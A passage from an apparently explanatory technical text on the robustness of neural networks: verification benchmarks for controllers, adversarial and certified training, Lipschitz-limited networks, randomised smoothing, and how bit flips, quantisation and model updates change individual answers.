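Most proofs about image classifiers cover very small regions. In one benchmark, a robot's camera in a furnished room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 questions, but a real robot's camera moves much further between two frames.

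Nobody can cover all possible images by proving robustness one neighbourhood at a time, either. With ε = 1/255 and 3,072 brightness values, a neighbourhood fills about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but nobody can say precisely which part isn't. A company that proves robustness around 10,000 photographs has a guarantee for every image in those neighbourhoods, but none for a new photograph outside them. It can only estimate from its sample how often a proof would succeed for new photographs.

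Attaching an image generator to the network can make the region more meaningful, as in a benchmark based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and draws what the camera would see. The controller steers from this picture. Together they form one network with four inputs, so the verifier can check ranges of positions and headings instead of pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 questions in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, and a real runway may look different.

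The objection that proofs are local has least force for controllers whose inputs are already a handful of measurements. A benchmark called cersyve has control tasks described by two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. Alongside the controller there is a second network, a safety certificate, which marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things about every state within the task's limits:

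- A state that the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety rules.
- If the system is in a state marked as safe, its next state is marked as safe too.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe indefinitely, because each step leads to another safe state. This argument doesn't rely on testing sample inputs. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 questions in this benchmark, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but many controllers don't need to be bigger.

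Other researchers try to prove properties of a controller and the machine it controls as they interact over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car ahead, which starts 79 to 100 metres away, suddenly slows down, and the verifier has to show that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds.

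The proof gets harder as the time span gets longer. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so it makes 50 decisions in five seconds. After each decision, the tool computes a set that includes every position and speed the cars could have reached, and this set becomes the input region for the next one. If the set is larger than necessary, the excess carries over into the next set and can grow. The problems therefore have narrow starting ranges, such as speeds within 0.2 metres per second of each other, and most have short time limits.

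All these proofs also depend on equations for the machine. In a benchmark about keeping a drone stable, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLUs. In 2026, two tools settled all 80 questions, 68 of them with proofs. Those proofs are exact for the imitation, and how far they apply to a real drone depends on how closely the imitation matches the drone's motion.

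## Can a network be made less sensitive to small input changes?

Attacks and proofs only measure how sensitive a network is. Engineers have three main ways to reduce that sensitivity. Adversarial training uses altered images as training examples, certified training favours networks that are easy to prove robust, and randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

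### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Mądry and colleagues lowered the highest loss that any allowed change to those images could cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with PGD, the multi-step gradient search:

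1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image, often for ten steps, to find a change that raises the loss.
3. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and search again, because the new parameters have different weaknesses.

The search takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times the usual computation. A single-step search takes much less, but the network may learn to resist only single-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast method failed in about half of its runs.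 With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 averaged 50.45%.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a network will resist small input changes, however many steps it uses. Its search for the most damaging change can miss it, so the loss that training lowers may be smaller than the true worst-case loss. Testers can only attack the finished network and measure how well it resists.

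### Would more computing close the gap?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% in 2023, according to Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the best results on the RobustBench ranking as of July 2026:

| Images | ε (maximum change) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
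|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three networks date from 2024, as do the newest entries in the ranking, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied what larger networks and more data could add. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million computer-generated images, then fitted a formula of this form:

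loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. Based on this formula, the previous record holder seemed too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.6%, compared with the record holder's 70.7%. The best network in the study reached 73.7%, after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

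The same analysis predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. An extrapolation across nine powers of ten could be far off, and it assumes training methods stay the same. Still, it suggests that closing the gap will take better methods, because larger runs alone would require too much computing. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that extra computing helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

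Some of the remaining failures may be due to a flaw in the specification, which requires the label "horse" even if an altered picture of a horse now looks like a deer. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. By their criteria, 727 were invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The exact number of invalid images is uncertain, because the only human judges were three people from one team.

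### Training for a proof

Adversarially trained networks are often hard to prove robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one that classified 72.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it proved none robust. The sample is small, but ten failures in a row would be extremely unlikely if the verifier could prove 72% of images robust.

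Certified training makes proofs easier by including a bound in the loss. For each training image, the program computes interval bounds on the scores of all the classes. It then calculates the loss as if the correct class scored at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. As Kohli and colleagues explain, this works because interval bounds are quick to compute and have a gradient that training can use.

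The two-ReLU network from the previous section shows the effect. It computes y = h₁ − h₂ and answers "chair" when y is positive. For the inputs 1 and 0.5 with ε = 0.3, interval bounds gave only y ≥ 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, although the true minimum was 0.4. Suppose training halves the weight on h₂, so that y = h₁ − 0.5h₂. The bound becomes

y ≥ 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35

and the proof succeeds. The true minimum is now 0.65, so the bound is also closer to the truth than before. But the change affects other inputs too. For 1 and −0.2, y rises from −0.4 to 0.2, and the label changes from "television" to "chair". If the object was a television, the easier proof has cost the network a correct answer.

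Training with the linear bounds that verifiers use produces worse networks than training with interval bounds, even though the linear bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier research. The first is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. A small change in a parameter can switch which straight line replaces a ReLU, so the loss may jump and its gradient becomes less useful for reducing it. The second is that training on interval bounds favours networks for which those bounds are nearly exact, as in the example, so the bounds become tighter during training. This doesn't happen with the linear bounds.

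Training only on interval bounds restricts the network too much and lowers its accuracy. Recent methods therefore mix two losses:

loss = (1 − w) × adversarial loss + w × interval loss

The mixture is no longer an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues varied w between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. As w fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

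In their version, the adversarial part of the loss is lower when the network's outputs match those of an adversarially trained network. The table compares this method with training on interval bounds alone.

| Images | ε | Interval loss only: ordinary / certified accuracy | Mixed loss: ordinary / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 79.2% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
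| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress in training with interval bound propagation (IBP) has been slower than published results suggest, especially for larger input changes (ε). At ε = 8/255, for example, a newer method improved certified accuracy by only half a percentage point. Most researchers report one setting of each method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. When they tuned each method across the whole range of this trade-off, no single method was best everywhere.

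Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the mixed-loss network had an accuracy of 36.7%. Its true robust accuracy on the test images is therefore between 35.8% and 36.7%, an unusually narrow range. This is less than half the 75.28% upper bound for the best adversarially trained network, though that network is far larger.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

SortNet had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.4%. Its design limits its Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. Dividing the margin by a known L gives a safe distance without a verifier. Multiplying the layers' constants usually overestimates L, but some designs avoid this.

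The original two-ReLU network is one of them. Its first layer turns x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which stretches every Euclidean distance by exactly √2. Its last layer, h₁ − h₂, stretches distances by at most √2, and a ReLU never stretches them, so the product is 2. Near x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, y equals 2x₂, so it does change at a rate of 2. The output at that point is 1, so the safe distance is 1/2, which is also the distance to the nearest failure, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Dividing the weights in both layers by √2 would reduce L to 1 without changing any label.

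Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to keep every layer's constant at or near 1. Engineers can add a penalty to the loss, calculate the weights with a formula that always produces an allowed layer, or restrict each training step so that the weights stay within the limit. The penalty alone only brings the constant close to 1. For a classifier with L = 1 and several scores, the safe Euclidean distance is

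margin / √2

The factor of √2 is needed because one score can fall while another rises. Training also has to enlarge the margins, or the guarantees will hold only for tiny input changes.

A large margin doesn't guarantee that a label will survive small input changes unless L is also limited. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a photograph, but a change of only about 0.07 was enough to make it misclassify the image. A Lipschitz-limited network had a margin of only about 0.34 on the same photograph, but its label was guaranteed to stay the same for any change up to 0.24.

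These networks used to be small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with up to two billion parameters:

| Images | Parameters | Euclidean distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

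The two ImageNet rows are for separate networks, each trained for its own distance. These figures can't be compared directly with the results at 8/255, which use a different distance. A change of Euclidean distance 0.14 can move one brightness value by 36 steps, but if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each value by less than one step.

This approach is hard to apply to transformers because their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for other image classifiers.

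### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each brightness value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a formula for how far the image can move before the majority label could change. Suppose the leading label has a probability of at least pA on a noisy copy and every other label has a probability of at most pB. If pA is greater than pB, the majority label stays the same for every change with a Euclidean size below

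R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The guarantee depends on the noise and makes no assumption about how the classifier works. If the image moves slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The probability of the leading label can therefore fall only gradually. After a move of distance d, it is still at least

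Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. In the example, this is about 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. It reaches 50% at 1.16, and beyond that another label could win.

Nobody can run the classifier on every possible noisy copy, so testers estimate pA from a sample. They use a small first sample to pick the leading label and a larger fresh sample to find a lower limit for its probability. If all N copies in the second sample get that label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is

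pA ≥ 0.001^(1/N)

This is the same reasoning as counting passes in a row to limit a failure rate. Even a perfect vote therefore gives only a limited radius:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on pA | Radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A thousand times as many runs makes the radius about two and a half times as large. The calculated radius could also be too large if the sample is unusually lucky. At 99.9% confidence, a company that certifies 10,000 photographs should expect up to about ten such errors. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the underlying network may still change its label if someone runs it once on a slightly altered image.

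More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 covers a photograph in heavy static, so engineers normally train the classifier on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the alternative of removing the noise from each copy before passing it to an existing classifier. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models, a kind of image generator, give the best results as denoisers. The large number of runs still limits how many images can be tested. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy but certified only 250 images, enough to measure certified accuracy to within about 6 percentage points.

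Bell-curve noise works well for Euclidean distance but gives weak guarantees for the maximum-change distance, because small changes to many brightness values add up to a large Euclidean change. A Euclidean radius of 1.16 allows every brightness value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about five steps, but allows less than one step in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Other kinds of noise give guarantees against other changes. For example, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) randomises the training labels to protect against someone who mislabels part of the training data.

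### What each method offers

The table lists Lipschitz-limited networks separately from networks trained on interval bounds because their guarantees work differently. For comparison, the ordinary networks that Bunzel matched to the robust ones had a median accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 83.1% on ImageNet.

| Method | What it guarantees | Changes covered | Size of network | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
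| Adversarial training | Nothing | Any kind the search can explore | Full-sized image classifiers | 93.6% on CIFAR-10, 78.8% on ImageNet |
| Certified training with interval bounds | The label, for each image a verifier can prove | Usually maximum change | Small, seven layers in the results above | On CIFAR-10, 79.2% at 2/255 and 53.7% at 8/255 |
| Lipschitz-limited network | The label, up to a distance found in one run | Usually Euclidean | Up to 2 billion parameters | 92.7% on CIFAR-10, 57.0% on ImageNet at distance 0.14 |
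| Randomised smoothing | The majority label, with a stated confidence | Euclidean, with bell-curve noise | Any size that can run thousands of times per image | Depends on the classifier and usually falls as σ rises |

An engineer who needs a proof for a small controller has good reason to try certified training. For a large image classifier, adversarial training keeps more accuracy on unaltered inputs than certified training does, but a better attack might still succeed.

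### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Robust networks are nearly always less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel examined 186 networks from RobustBench, and none matched the best ordinary classifier for its dataset. That comparison exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have different designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. One ImageNet network was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart's figure came from an older training recipe, which might explain the difference.

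Melis and colleagues saw the same trade-off with one design. They trained two networks to copy the answers of an adversarially trained one. The first, trained only on ordinary images, had an ordinary accuracy of 81.3% and a robust accuracy of 0.5% at 8/255. The second, trained on attacked images, had an ordinary accuracy of 77.1%, about 4 points lower, and a robust accuracy of 41.6%, about 41 points higher.

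Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off can be unavoidable. Suppose one clear feature of an image predicts its label 95% of the time, while thousands of faint features together predict it almost perfectly. A tiny change to the image can reverse the faint features but not the clear one. A network that relies on the faint features is almost perfect on ordinary images but fails under attack, while a network that uses only the clear feature is 95% accurate in both cases. This fits the evidence from Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks learn faint but predictive patterns.

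However, if the correct label is the same throughout every neighbourhood, a classifier that always gave the correct label would be perfectly accurate and robust. Any conflict between accuracy and robustness would then have to come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training. The condition doesn't hold in Tsipras and colleagues' example, because a small change can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other.

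The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that making a network robust can sometimes cause errors on real photographs. If a small change can make a horse look like a deer, a robust network must still label the changed image a horse, and may then mislabel a genuine deer that looks the same. By their count, this problem affects at most 727 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255, and it should affect fewer at a smaller ε.

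Progress since 2017 also counts against a fixed trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the current leader beats Mądry and colleagues' network by about 6 percentage points in ordinary accuracy and 31 in robust accuracy. A comparison in *Robust Alignment* (2026) of two training methods, AWP and SOVR, gives mixed evidence:

| Method | CIFAR-10: ordinary / robust accuracy | CIFAR-100: ordinary / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
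| AWP | 81.1% / 50.1% | 54.1% / 25.2% |
| SOVR | 81.9% / 49.4% | 52.1% / 24.3% |

On CIFAR-10, each method was better on one measure, but on CIFAR-100, AWP was better on both. Current methods therefore usually reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, but the size of the loss isn't fixed, and only part of it seems to come from the task itself.

### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

A guarantee under one measure of distance always implies some guarantee under another, but the implied guarantee can be very small. If a label is guaranteed not to change when every brightness value changes by up to 8/255, the same holds for any Euclidean change of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. That is less than a quarter of the smallest distance in Hu and colleagues' results. In the other direction, a Euclidean guarantee of 0.42 on a CIFAR-10 image covers changes of up to just under two brightness steps in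 every value.

A network may be robust to changes beyond those these guarantees cover, but Athalye and colleagues reported limited protection, which is a reason to test each new kind of change. Bunzel warns that networks' ranking under AutoAttack may differ from their ranking on corrupted images or on photographs unlike those used in training.

Engineers can train against a different kind of input change by altering the inner search. For rotations, the search would look for the angle that causes the highest loss instead of changing individual pixels.

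## What happens when the parameters change slightly?

The attacks, proofs and training methods described so far deal with changes to a network's input, not to its stored numbers. Those numbers change too, sometimes by accident and often on purpose. If one flipped bit in the fee function turned the stored price 9 into 73, every parcel from 6 to 20 kg would cost €73, and a test at 12 kg would reveal the error. A network stores millions or billions of numbers, and changing one of them can shift the output for almost any input.

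### Where the changes come from

Cosmic radiation or an unusually low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Rotated Robustness*), and an attacker can sometimes flip chosen bits. Analog chips, by contrast, store each weight as a physical quantity that varies slightly from device to device, so every parameter is slightly wrong at once.

Engineers also change parameters intentionally. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits to save memory and time. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3, and no weight within that range moves by more than 0.05. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Fine-tuning adjusts many parameters slightly, and a new version of a model may replace them all.

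(Mutation testing makes similar changes, but only to judge a test suite. Rounding during the computation, as opposed to rounding the stored numbers, is a matter for the next section.)

### Why most random changes do little

For a small change to one parameter, the effect is roughly

change in output ≈ gradient × change in parameter

where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. In Bollig's second network, lowering one weight by 0.03 lowered the output by 0.227 for the inputs 4 and 9, so the gradient there is about 7.6. The same formula works for the loss. When many parameters change, their effects add up.

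Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives the outputs of 100 neurons, each equal to 1, and the "chair" score exceeds the "television" score by 1. Lowering all 100 "chair" weights by 0.005 and raising all 100 "television" weights by 0.005 closes the gap. If each weight is instead randomly raised or lowered by 0.005, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically changes by only √200 × 0.005, or about 0.07. For the same reason, networks resist random noise in an image but not a deliberately chosen change. For a billion equally sensitive parameters, the worst-case effect would be about 32,000 times as large as the typical effect.

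In practice, changing a trained network's parameters usually does little harm. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the weights of a well-known image classifier and retrained the rest, with no loss of accuracy. Language models with 4-bit weights are widely used because the reduced precision often barely lowers their benchmark scores.

### One flipped bit can be enough

Flipping a single bit can change a parameter by a large amount. The common 16-bit format FP16 stores a number as a sign, a five-bit exponent and a ten-bit fraction. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, or 14, and the format subtracts 15 to get 2⁻¹. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11110, or 30, which changes 0.5 to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 only to about 0.5005, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.5.

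A weight of 32,768 is easy to detect in a layer where all the others lie between −1 and 1. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, showed that flipping a single bit can do serious damage even when the weight stays within the normal range. They searched seven open language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters for the most harmful single bit, allowing only flips that kept the weight between the lowest and highest values already in its layer. The models used BF16, another 16-bit format. The table shows accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

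| Model | Before | After one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the damaged models had stopped giving usable answers, not just lost knowledge. Each score comes from only 100 questions, but that is enough here, because a model that guessed at random would get all 100 wrong about three times in ten trillion. The researchers reported the best of three runs, so the table shows that such a bit exists in each model, but not how reliably an attacker would find it. The attack assumes that the attacker knows all the parameters and can alter the computer's memory.

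Such bits are extremely rare. In Qwen3-14B, Guo and colleagues found 40 bits, out of about 237 billion, that could each push accuracy below chance. They tested only a shortlist, so there may be others. Even so, a random fault would almost certainly miss all of them.

Random faults can still cause a collapse when there are many of them. Liu and Chen flipped bits at random in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a rate of three per 10,000. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity stayed near its normal level in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

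The researchers examined some of the collapses and found single bits that could reproduce the damage alone. These flips were harmful because the affected weights were multiplied by unusually large values. If a neuron's output is x and the weight on it changes by Δ, the next layer's input changes by x × Δ. All the harmful flips they traced were in weights attached to one channel of the network, whose values reached about 6, while most others stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error in a weight could therefore change the next layer's input about 30 times as much there as it would at a value of 0.2.

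Other researchers had already found that even a very large network can depend heavily on a few parameters. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that some language models contain a "super weight", a single parameter whose removal destroys the model's ability to write coherent text.

### The same accuracy can hide different answers

Most evidence that quantisation is harmless comes from average accuracy. As with changes of prompt, accuracy can stay the same while individual answers flip. Two definitions from *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) show why:

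- change in accuracy = (share of answers that went from wrong to right) − (share that went from right to wrong)
- flip rate = the sum of the same two shares

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work by Dutta and colleagues showing that a compressed language model can be as accurate as the original yet answer many questions differently. Newer measurements show how far the number of changed answers can diverge from the change in accuracy.

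Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score answers so that training or a later selection step can favour the better ones. They checked which answer each model preferred in 2,985 pairs, before and after storing its weights in 4 bits. The storage methods included plain rounding to the nearest value and NF4, a format with more of its 16 values near zero.

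| Reward model | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Plain rounding | 87.54% | 82.58% | 12.33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 88.41% | 88.38% | 3.99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain rounding | 93.20% | 92.86% | 3.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | 95.08% | 94.87% | 1.21% |

The Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 0.03 points of accuracy, a net loss of one correct decision. But 119 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

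The changed decisions were mostly close calls. If rounding adds bell-curve noise of typical size σ to the gap m between two scores, the probability that the preference flips is

Φ(−|m| / σ)

The predicted chance of a flip is 50% when the scores are equal, 16% when the gap equals σ and 2.3% when it is twice σ. Between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred at gaps below 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations of model and method, but it sometimes underestimated them for chatbots acting as judges. It still helps explain why small models are more fragile. With NF4, about 25% of the smallest Qwen model's decisions had gaps below 2σ, compared with 7% for the largest.

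Close calls matter more when a system makes many comparisons. Shewale and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem. Quantisation changed the chosen solution for 15% to 66% of problems, depending on the model and method, but changed the final answer for only 3% to 10%, because many solutions reach the same answer. The flips do not always cancel out. When the wrong solutions were designed to be persuasive, plain rounding caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones in one family of models, though NF4 had the opposite effect in another family.

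Models that read images behave similarly. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that storing such a model in 4 bits barely changed its accuracy but flipped 265 of 9,000 answers, about 3%.

A language model's smallest decision when producing text is the choice of the next token. In an earlier example, a model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If rounding moves 0.06 from "all" to "the", the top token changes, but if it moves 0.06 the other way, the top token stays the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies, including quantised, pruned and randomly perturbed ones. The alterations narrowed the gap between the two most likely tokens about as often as they widened it.

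Felicio also found that the share of positions where the top token changed is close to the total probability that moved from some tokens to others, averaged over a text. If 5% of the probability moves on average, about 5% of the top tokens change. At 2 bits per weight, the models broke down and 94% to 100% of top tokens changed. These comparisons gave both copies the same preceding text. When a model generates text freely, a changed token becomes part of its later input, so one change can lead to others.

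### What an update does to earlier test results

Updating a network raises the same problem on a larger scale, because developers expect some answers to change. Researchers call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips can disrupt other software even when the new version is better on average.

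Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +4.8 points | 85 of 1,047 (8%) |
| Qwen2.5 → 3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
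| Qwen2.5 → 3 | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |

The models always chose their most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause these changes. But Qwen3 has different layer sizes from Qwen2.5, so that update replaced the network instead of slightly adjusting it.

Some of the lost answers in the last row were probably lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a correction for this. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options:

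losses expected from guessing = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

The old Qwen model got 41.5% of 3,000 questions right and the new one about 43.6%. With ten options per question, the formula gives the share of losses expected from guessing as 0.065 × 0.564, or 3.7% of the questions, which is about 110. That leaves about 255 losses that guessing wouldn't explain, or one in five of the answers the old model had right.

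Harmon and colleagues applied the correction to nearly 30 cases of fine-tuning and other further training. Losses were mostly low to moderate. The largest losses were often in culture and general knowledge and the largest gains were in mathematics and logic, a pattern that an average over all subjects would hide. The figures include some noise because the researchers sampled tokens at random, so a model's answers can vary between runs even without further training. Some losses also arose because the form of an answer made it hard to extract. For example, a model specialised for programming might follow a question about a US president with code.

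On MMLU-Pro, the old model's confidence gives testers a fair guide to which answers an update will break. When Sheng and Lu compared random pairs of one broken and one preserved answer, the old model had been less confident in the broken answer 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, the figure was only 44% to 64%.

A tester can rerun the old suite and compare answers one by one, as programmers do after changing ordinary code. This finds regressions among the tested inputs. As after any retraining, the old pass rate is no longer evidence of how the network behaves on untested inputs.

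Developers can also try to prevent negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes a way to teach an image classifier new classes while preserving the margins of the old ones, though the network may learn the new classes less well. Sheng and Lu instead tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The best signal of risk in each of three trials caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips, but only one trial showed a clear net gain in accuracy, because the old model also got some of the returned questions wrong.

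### Why proofs about parameters are harder

Testing can cover only some of the possible changes to a network, so it would be useful to prove that no change within a given tolerance causes a failure. A verifier that looks for failing inputs relies on the parameters being fixed. Take a network with one input x and two weights, v and w:

y = v × max(0, w × x)

If v = 2 and w = 3, y is 6x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Both cases are linear, so linear programming handles them well. If we instead fix the input at x = 1 and let v and w vary between 0.8 and 1.25, the output is v × w, the product of two unknowns.

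In a linear problem, the point halfway between two solutions is also a solution. Here, the pairs (0.8, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.8) both give an output of exactly 1, but the point halfway between them, (1.025, 1.025), gives about 1.051.

The solutions can also be harder to write down. If the network uses the same weight twice, so that v = w, its output for an input of 1 can be exactly 2 only when w = √2, which cannot be written as a fraction. By contrast, when only the inputs vary and the parameters are fractions, if a violation exists, one can always be written with reasonably short fractions and checked quickly, as the class NP requires.

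Wurm proves that finding a fault among the allowed parameter values is complete for a different class, ∃ℝ, meaning that the problem belongs to ∃ℝ and is as hard as any other problem in it. ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. The class contains NP and is probably larger, though nobody has proved that it is larger.

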